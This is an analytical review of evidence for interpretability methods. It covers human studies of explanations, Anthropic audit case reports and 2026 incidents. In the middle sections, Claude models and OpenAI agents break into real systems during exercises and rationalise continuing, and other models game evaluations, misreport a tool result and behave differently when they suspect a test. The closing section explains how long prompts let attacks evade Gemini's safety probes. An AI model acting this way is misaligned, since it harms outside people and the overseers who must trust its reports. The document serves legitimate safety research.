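### Looking for a cue that nobody mentioned

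A spurious cue is a detail that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. For example, a model might detect arthritis in knee X-rays from a tag that one hospital prints on its images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose such a cue to someone who doesn't know to look for it.

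They added cues to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. When the cue was added to a new image, the models they classed as faulty gave the associated answer more than 85% of the time. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They randomly selected which participants to warn about possible spurious cues.

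The study compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone. One was a heatmap, and another showed the training images that most influenced the prediction. The third, TCAV, measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
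|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Heatmaps and TCAV seemed to raise some doubt, since the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the faulty one, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. With a warning, only people using TCAV rejected the faulty model. An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can more simply add the tag to some images and see whether the answers change.

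Heatmaps could also raise false alarms, because in a separate comparison without human participants they often highlighted the cue in models that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a new way of scoring explanation methods to argue, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Such a score can show that the cue is present in the explanations, but Adebayo and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may not act on it.

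### Clinicians with a biased model

The largest of these experiments involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed them written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each case.

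The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, and were randomly assigned to see these with or without heatmaps of the X-ray. For three of the six cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

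| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced this loss by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or made accuracy slightly worse. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

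This result matters for regulation because guidance from US authorities had recommended explanations as a way for clinicians to catch a model's errors. The clinicians in this study resembled AuditBench's agents, who often had a relevant clue but did not reach the right hypothesis. A busy doctor who sees a bright patch over the bones may know where the model found its evidence without realizing that it is using bone density to guess the patient's age.

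The clinicians worked on written cases, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, so the size of the harm could be different in a hospital. But the random assignment makes the experiment much better evidence about heatmaps than a survey of clinicians' opinions.

### Newer experiments

More recent studies mostly agree that the AI's prediction improves people's performance and that an explanation adds little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scan again, since the heatmap was always shown last.

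Many newer studies use explanations written by language models, which are easier to read than heatmaps. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses.

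The researchers expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four conditions (*p* = 0.44). Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which should have made an unreliable model easier to notice. In many real jobs, people wait months for such feedback or never get it.

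Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got different results on different tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their first experiment, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

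The second experiment had 100 people and used similar puzzles. The third had 80 people and used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each condition had 20 people, and the AI answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| Task and support | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: prediction and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
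| Puzzles: prediction and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: prediction and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, none of the additions to the AI's answer made a significant difference to accuracy. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have scored 69.5%, higher than people scored with any of the additions. The researchers calculated this afterwards from answers they already had, so the rule needs a test on new people.

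The LSAT result is the most encouraging in this group. People given AI explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still missed more than half of its errors. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60% right. The explanations may have helped because both they and the LSAT questions are in words, so a reader can check the argument step by step. The study was small, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably because one was copied by mistake.

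The evidence has changed a little since 2023. Explanations can help on a task where people can check them, but Orgad and colleagues still cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve performance, so they recommend testing them on people. The LSAT result is also weak evidence about white-box methods, because a language model's written argument is part of its output. A person can use a good argument for an answer even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

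### Teaching grandmasters from a model's activations

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave people information from inside a model and scored what they did with it. The model was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. The researchers wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to top players.

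AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation along the continuation AlphaZero chose and *z*⁻ the activation along a worse one. Among the directions that fit, they chose one with few large entries, to keep the concept simple. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and discarded the 97.6% of concepts that failed this test of teachability. They also removed concepts that human games represented as well as AlphaZero's did.

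Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
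| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3 with this mixture of rises and falls. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error, rather than seven times.

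A larger problem is that no grandmasters studied other positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. They did run the right control on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of strong players could have studied random positions in the same way. Without that group, we can't tell whether the concepts taught the players more than they would have learned by simply studying AlphaZero's games, as chess players already do.

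Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. Its results make it plausible that people can learn something from a model's activations, but not that they would then win more games or that the method would work for less exceptional players.

### Why trust and satisfaction are poor outcome measures

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than scoring their decisions. The review of medical imaging includes a survey of 97 clinicians who gave heatmaps high ratings for trust and clarity, but a survey can't show whether heatmaps improved their diagnoses. Another study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation and found that one was clearly better for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the study could not show whether that explanation would help a radiologist read a scan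 more accurately.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness to depend on it. The study measured reliance both by asking people and by counting how often they used the AI's predictions. Counting is an improvement on asking alone, but more reliance is good only when the model is right. A heatmap that made the clinicians trust the biased model more would have raised their ratings while harming their patients.

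Ratings sometimes agree with performance. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the AI explanations scored highest on clarity, understanding, trust and accuracy. But people rated the probabilities slightly higher for trust than the expert explanations on average (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5), and did worse with the probabilities. Ratings are even less dependable when explanations are deliberately deceptive. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones.

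### Explanation methods as potential diagnostics

Some machine-learning researchers argue that an explanation method should count only as a potential diagnostic until someone has tested it on a specific use. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" the patient's health in general. Similarly, they say, developers should name the fault a method is supposed to find instead of promising that it builds trust or helps with debugging.

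Suppose an engineer worries that a model recognises tennis rackets by the players holding them. She and the method's developers would first agree on that exact question and check that no simpler test answers it. They would then check whether the explanations are faithful to the model and, separately, whether they are useful to her. To test usefulness, they would train some models that depend on the players and some that don't, and see whether engineers with the explanations can tell which is which. A faithful explanation can fail this test because the engineer may not notice what it shows or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

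Experiments with people can be impractical because they need so many participants. If each person does one task, a study needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. Few laboratories could recruit that many engineers once, let alone for every use. The proposal is to start with a simulated user, a program that applies a fixed rule to the explanations, such as "reject the model if the heatmap mostly covers the player". If this program can't separate good models from bad ones, the developers can improve the method before they recruit anyone. A good result would not show whether people would follow the rule.

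Most methods have not been tested with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* started from 18,254 papers and found 253 that mentioned people evaluating a method, of which 128 had run a human study. The search may have missed studies that used other terms, but it counted any kind of human study, including those that only collected opinions.

The newest methods have even less evidence of this kind. For SAEs, the closest equivalent is the four-team auditing game, which was too small to separate the effect of SAEs from that of the other tools. The main evidence that natural language autoencoders help auditors comes from AI agents, which can read thousands of descriptions without getting tired. We don't yet know whether human auditors given the same descriptions would find more faults or spend their time checking false leads.

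## Case reports from real model audits and incident investigations

A medical case report is a detailed account of one or a few patients that doctors publish because something about the case is new. The first published report of what became known as AIDS was a case report from the US Centers for Disease Control in June 1981. It described five young men in Los Angeles with a kind of pneumonia that healthy people almost never get. Doctors elsewhere learned from it what to look for, but not how common the disease was, what caused it or how to treat it.

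AI developers now publish accounts, similar to medical case reports, of using interpretability methods on models that they are about to release or that have already misbehaved. Unlike auditing experiments, these cases involve real decisions and faults that nobody planted. But it is harder to show that a tool helped than to show that a disease exists. Five patients with a rare pneumonia prove that it occurs, whereas an investigator who finds the cause of a fault after reading a model's activations might have found it anyway from the transcripts (the records of what the model read, wrote and did) or by running the model again.

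### Steering a model that suspects a test

During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave worse in real use. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, steered the model away from them and repeated the tests. According to the system card Anthropic released with the model in September 2025, the model then misbehaved more in some of the tests, though generally no more than earlier Claude models.

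Researchers could already see in the transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested, but they couldn't tell how it would have behaved without that suspicion. They can investigate this without examining the model's internals by making the tests more realistic, although the model may notice giveaways that they miss. This is one of the better cases for an interpretability method because it addressed a question that mattered to the release and was hard to answer with black-box tests.

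The answer was still uncertain. Steering can disrupt a model in other ways, so a rise in misbehaviour is informative only if steering equally hard in random directions causes less of it. If a steered model still behaves well, the steering may have failed to remove its suspicion that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some evidence on this from the later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic tried similar steering on nine safety tests. On six of them, the model showed almost no suspicion before steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced how often it mentioned being tested.

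### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. Yet when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to its activations, one of the resulting descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

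To measure how often this happened, they took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and obtained an NLA description for each. A language model then checked whether each description referred to being tested. If any of the 50 did, the whole transcript counted as showing awareness.

By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, which included coding tests. On seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. For comparison, the researchers applied the method to 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, and it flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. The rate for ordinary users' conversations was also low, though not zero.

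The researchers treat 4% as a rough noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation slightly above 5% is therefore not clearly different from real work. The grader agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that check is too small to rule out a grader that wrongly flags one description in a thousand, which would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The low rate on real work is more reassuring about the grader than this check is.

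Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed in the ways they expected. It was higher on evaluations than on real work. When they rewrote eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

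These checks are weaker than they look. Steering changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the descriptions could change even if nothing we would call a belief did. The other two results could have come from a language model that read only the text and guessed whether it was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards might work as well. They prefer NLAs because a question prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. These are good reasons to compare the two methods, but they don't show which is more accurate.

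On the blackmail test, reading the transcripts revealed the model's suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA did. This was partly because the researchers applied the NLA to only 50 random tokens per response, which can easily miss one remark among thousands of tokens. But the NLA's descriptions did not include the suspicion even at tokens next to such a remark. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare conditions, and Anthropic plans to include it in future audits.

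### Two faults traced with NLAs

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it and hardly mentioned any others.

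The model seemed to be guessing users' native languages from slight cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Without an NLA, an engineer might still have found the training examples whose prompts and replies are in different languages. The fault is a reason to look for such examples, and a simple program can list them. The champagne test didn't need access to the activations either. Still, the NLA gave the researchers a specific idea, and they found matching examples in the data, which is what a good case report should show. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the fault.

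In the second case, the transcripts revealed the fault and the NLA helped to explain it. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to hide it.

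They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. The graph also showed that the model computed an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. A transcript could not have distinguished these explanations, although repeating the task with sums too hard for the model to do without the tool would have been a useful black-box test.

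### False statements and independent checks

Critics object that NLA descriptions can be false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree. They found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer during training. If a description can include a made-up quotation, it can also wrongly attribute a suspicion to the model, and only the quotation can be checked against the text. The researchers measured accuracy only for claims about the text, so their figures don't show how often claims about the model's thinking are true.

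They reply that they use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then confirm them by other means. How much this helps depends on how independent those means are of the NLA. The faulty training examples are excellent corroboration, because they would be in the data whatever the NLA produced. The attribution graph is less independent, since it also interprets the same model's internals, but the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake about a sum. Finding the same claim at neighbouring tokens is the weakest check, because one NLA can make the same error on similar activations.

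Corroboration establishes that a particular conclusion is sound, but not how many of the NLA's other suggestions were wrong. An NLA could save an investigator a lot of time if one suggestion in three survives checking, but if only one in 300 does, rereading the transcript would probably be a better use of that time.

### When Claude attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a simulated company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, one of them leaked a password, and the model used that password to enter a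 security company's database.

The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The investigators had used several methods to test the explanation.

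| What investigators did | What they found for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Read the reasoning the model wrote during the incident | It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions |
| Showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Replayed the decision to upload the package, with added signs that the internet was real | The share of replays that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside the exercise about as often as before |
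| Asked whether it might be doing harm, with or without a promise of privacy | It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers with the promise and 13% without |
| Compared activations with those that usually precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions where it called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in matched text |
| Applied an NLA to 234 actions where it called the environment simulated | Descriptions suggested that the environment was real for 44 of them (19%) |

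The first four rows are enough to overturn the July explanation, and they required no access to activations. The model could recognise the evidence when it saw it in isolation, and more evidence hardly changed its behaviour. In a further replay that stated unambiguously that one server was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

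The last two rows instead concern whether the model privately doubted what it wrote. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive". That seems right, particularly for the NLA result, because Anthropic gives no comparable rate for an exercise that really was simulated. Some descriptions mention a "real" payment page or a wallet that is "real, funded", which could just mean that the page or wallet worked. The NLA, which started as a copy of Mythos 5, might also have recognised on its own that the evidence was real, as fresh copies of the model usually did.

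The NLA also described some of the model's answers to investigators as rationalisations. This signal was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" may simply be an accurate description of the text.

Anthropic did look for a comparison in the case of a second model, an unreleased one that broke into an outside company's system. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of these it carried on with its task anyway. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. It gave no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But if that group was the remaining 15 answers, the comparison is weak, because a signal present in 5% of answers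 would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote openly that its target was a real company, so investigators had no hidden belief to look for. They wanted to know why it attacked anyway, and replays showed fairly clearly that it had assumed it had permission. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%.

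Anthropic says it most trusts written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But taking the model's reasoning at face value misled Anthropic in July. Experience with a method helps investigators notice its mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the method is accurate. The replays did more than either method to correct the error. Unlike ordinary self-reports, they show what the model does when the facts change.

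The decisions that followed did not depend on activations either. Anthropic added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It also compared Mythos 5 with a version that had more training in respecting limits. The median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, was 4 for Mythos 5 and 2 for the other version. Anthropic concluded that leaving some of this training out of Mythos 5 had been a mistake.

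### A second investigation by the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar incident in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI, 10 of 122 runs with several models included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone.

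UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on the same day in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes UK AISI's experiments, which used the model's actions, answers and full written reasoning. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet.

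After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often justified the attack with bad arguments, such as that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one.

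The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", which is essentially Anthropic's diagnosis of the earlier incident. UK AISI reached it without the T-lens (the comparison with words such as "perhaps") or NLA evidence that Anthropic had used. The two organisations discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is not entirely independent, but it is still good evidence that replays and questions were enough to diagnose this fault.

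Questioning models also has weaknesses, because the results can depend on which question is asked. Six of the seven models UK AISI tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Investigators who had asked only the second question would have thought the problem much less widespread.

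The two organisations also disagree about why newer Claude models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the reason could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, based on Claude Opus 5.5's written reasoning, that awareness explains part of that model's improvement. They excluded another company's model, GPT-6 Astra, from these experiments because it recognised simulations too often.

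Replays can't easily resolve this, because every replay is a simulation and the model may notice. Steering the newer models away from suspecting a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be more direct and could provide evidence that transcripts cannot. If the models then attacked much more often, and random steering did not have the same effect, training would explain less of their lower attack rate.

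### The attack on Hugging Face

The most prominent incident of 2026 involved OpenAI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of these agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how their work was being graded. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident.

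In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), METR's David Rein says that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in the agents' written reasoning and in computer logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. Investigators with such records can establish who did what, and often why, without examining a model's activations. Any count of interpretability's successes should therefore also report incidents like these, where investigators relied on other evidence.

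Anthropic also investigated a possible cause by building a simplified simulation of the attack and running eight of its released models in it. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's agents had learned the behaviour in the same way, but doesn't prove it.

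Transcripts may become less useful. Rein warns that future agents could tamper with the records, and in December 2026 UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening. Developers therefore have good reason to keep working on methods that don't rely on what a model writes. But the 2026 incidents can't show how well those methods would work against a model that hides evidence of its actions, because the models involved left so much evidence behind.

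### Why METR accepted Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, partly because of its alignment assessments. Evidence from activations would mainly bear on this second claim.

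In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

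Interpretability can't have contributed much to this agreement, because if a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, the risk is low whatever its activations contain. That argument will weaken as models become more capable, and evidence that they have no harmful aims will then matter more. Judging by METR's verdict, Anthropic doesn't yet have enough of that evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not re-examine the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that it did not change its conclusions.

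### Successes without a denominator

Measuring how often interpretability helps in real investigations requires a count of the investigations in which people tried it. The published cases can't provide that count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, chose theirs to familiarise readers with NLAs.

Anthropic's September report is a better source because it includes disappointing results. It reports evidence from activations for two of the four incidents, and in both the evidence was only weakly suggestive. But with only two cases, the true rate at which interpretability settles the question could plausibly be as high as 78%, since two failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty at that rate. The incidents were also unusual, and methods that help little with a security exercise might do better on a language fault.

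The evidence should include problems that audits missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit did not lead it to expect misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A better NLA would not have filled that gap, because an NLA can describe only the activations a model produces in the situations investigators try.

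Anthropic's transcript searches show how useful a proper count can be. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but overlooked the set containing the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Interpretability teams could keep a similar record with little extra work if investigators wrote down their conclusions before and after looking at the activations. They would then know how often they had changed their conclusions after seeing the activations, and could check later whether the new conclusions were more accurate.

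## Evidence from monitors in deployed systems

A monitor built into a product scores traffic continuously, whereas investigators apply interpretability methods to a few transcripts after something has gone wrong. The monitor's developer can therefore count how often it raises an alarm and how often the alarm is right. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all described monitoring systems that rely partly on probes.

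### What a decision to deploy tells outsiders

A company's decision to deploy a monitor is some evidence that the monitor works. The company pays to run it and hears from customers who are wrongly blocked, so it has reasons to drop a monitor that does nothing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Companies seldom spend that much on something their engineers consider useless, and those engineers have seen data that outsiders haven't.

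Deployment is weaker evidence of usefulness for probes than for more expensive methods, because probes cost almost nothing. A company may also deploy a monitor to reassure regulators or customers. And its engineers will notice false alarms much more easily than misses, because a biology student who gets a refusal may complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon won't. A monitor could therefore miss most of its targets without the company noticing.

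Hospitals have had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses patients' electronic records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was one of the most widely deployed tools of its kind when outside researchers found in 2021 that it performed far worse than its developer had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies, which range from slightly worse than guessing to quite good. A hospital could not have predicted how well the model would perform there from the number of other hospitals that had installed it.

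The developer released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained locally, whereas the original used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This was a clear improvement, but the model still raised many alerts, few of them correct, and its performance varied a lot between institutions. According to the same study, health systems commonly install such tools without validating them internally, so the model's adoption by hundreds of hospitals doesn't mean that each had tested it independently.

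### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect when a user is asking Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. These requests are difficult to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

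The researchers trained the probes on one set of prompts, chose thresholds using a validation set and measured errors on a test set. No prompt appeared in more than one set. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google service, while the user traffic in the other two sets came from another. The ordinary prompts in the validation set were all unrelated to programming, and those in the test set were all about programming. The test set also included kinds of input missing from the training data, such as prompts of up to about a million tokens. Few accuracy studies of probes are this strict, and the long prompts exposed a serious failure.

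A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average over all *n* tokens in the prompt:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j* and *w* is the direction the probe has learned. A 50-token request for an attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of the average. The linear probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of them but only 10.0% of short attacks.

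Training the attention probe on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. One of the probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average missed 0.4% of long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, because a long prompt has more tokens that could score highly by accident. If one token in a million did so, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one.

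The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

score = max over *t* of (Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *α*ⱼ)

The sums cover the ten tokens ending at *t*, *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *α*ⱼ is its learned weight. A single stray token usually has little effect on the score of its ten-token run, but a harmful sentence still stands out. Although this probe was trained only on shorter prompts, it missed just 3.0% of the long attacks.

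The table compares it with the original attention probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text of each prompt and judged whether it was an attack.

| Test data | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
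| Missed short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
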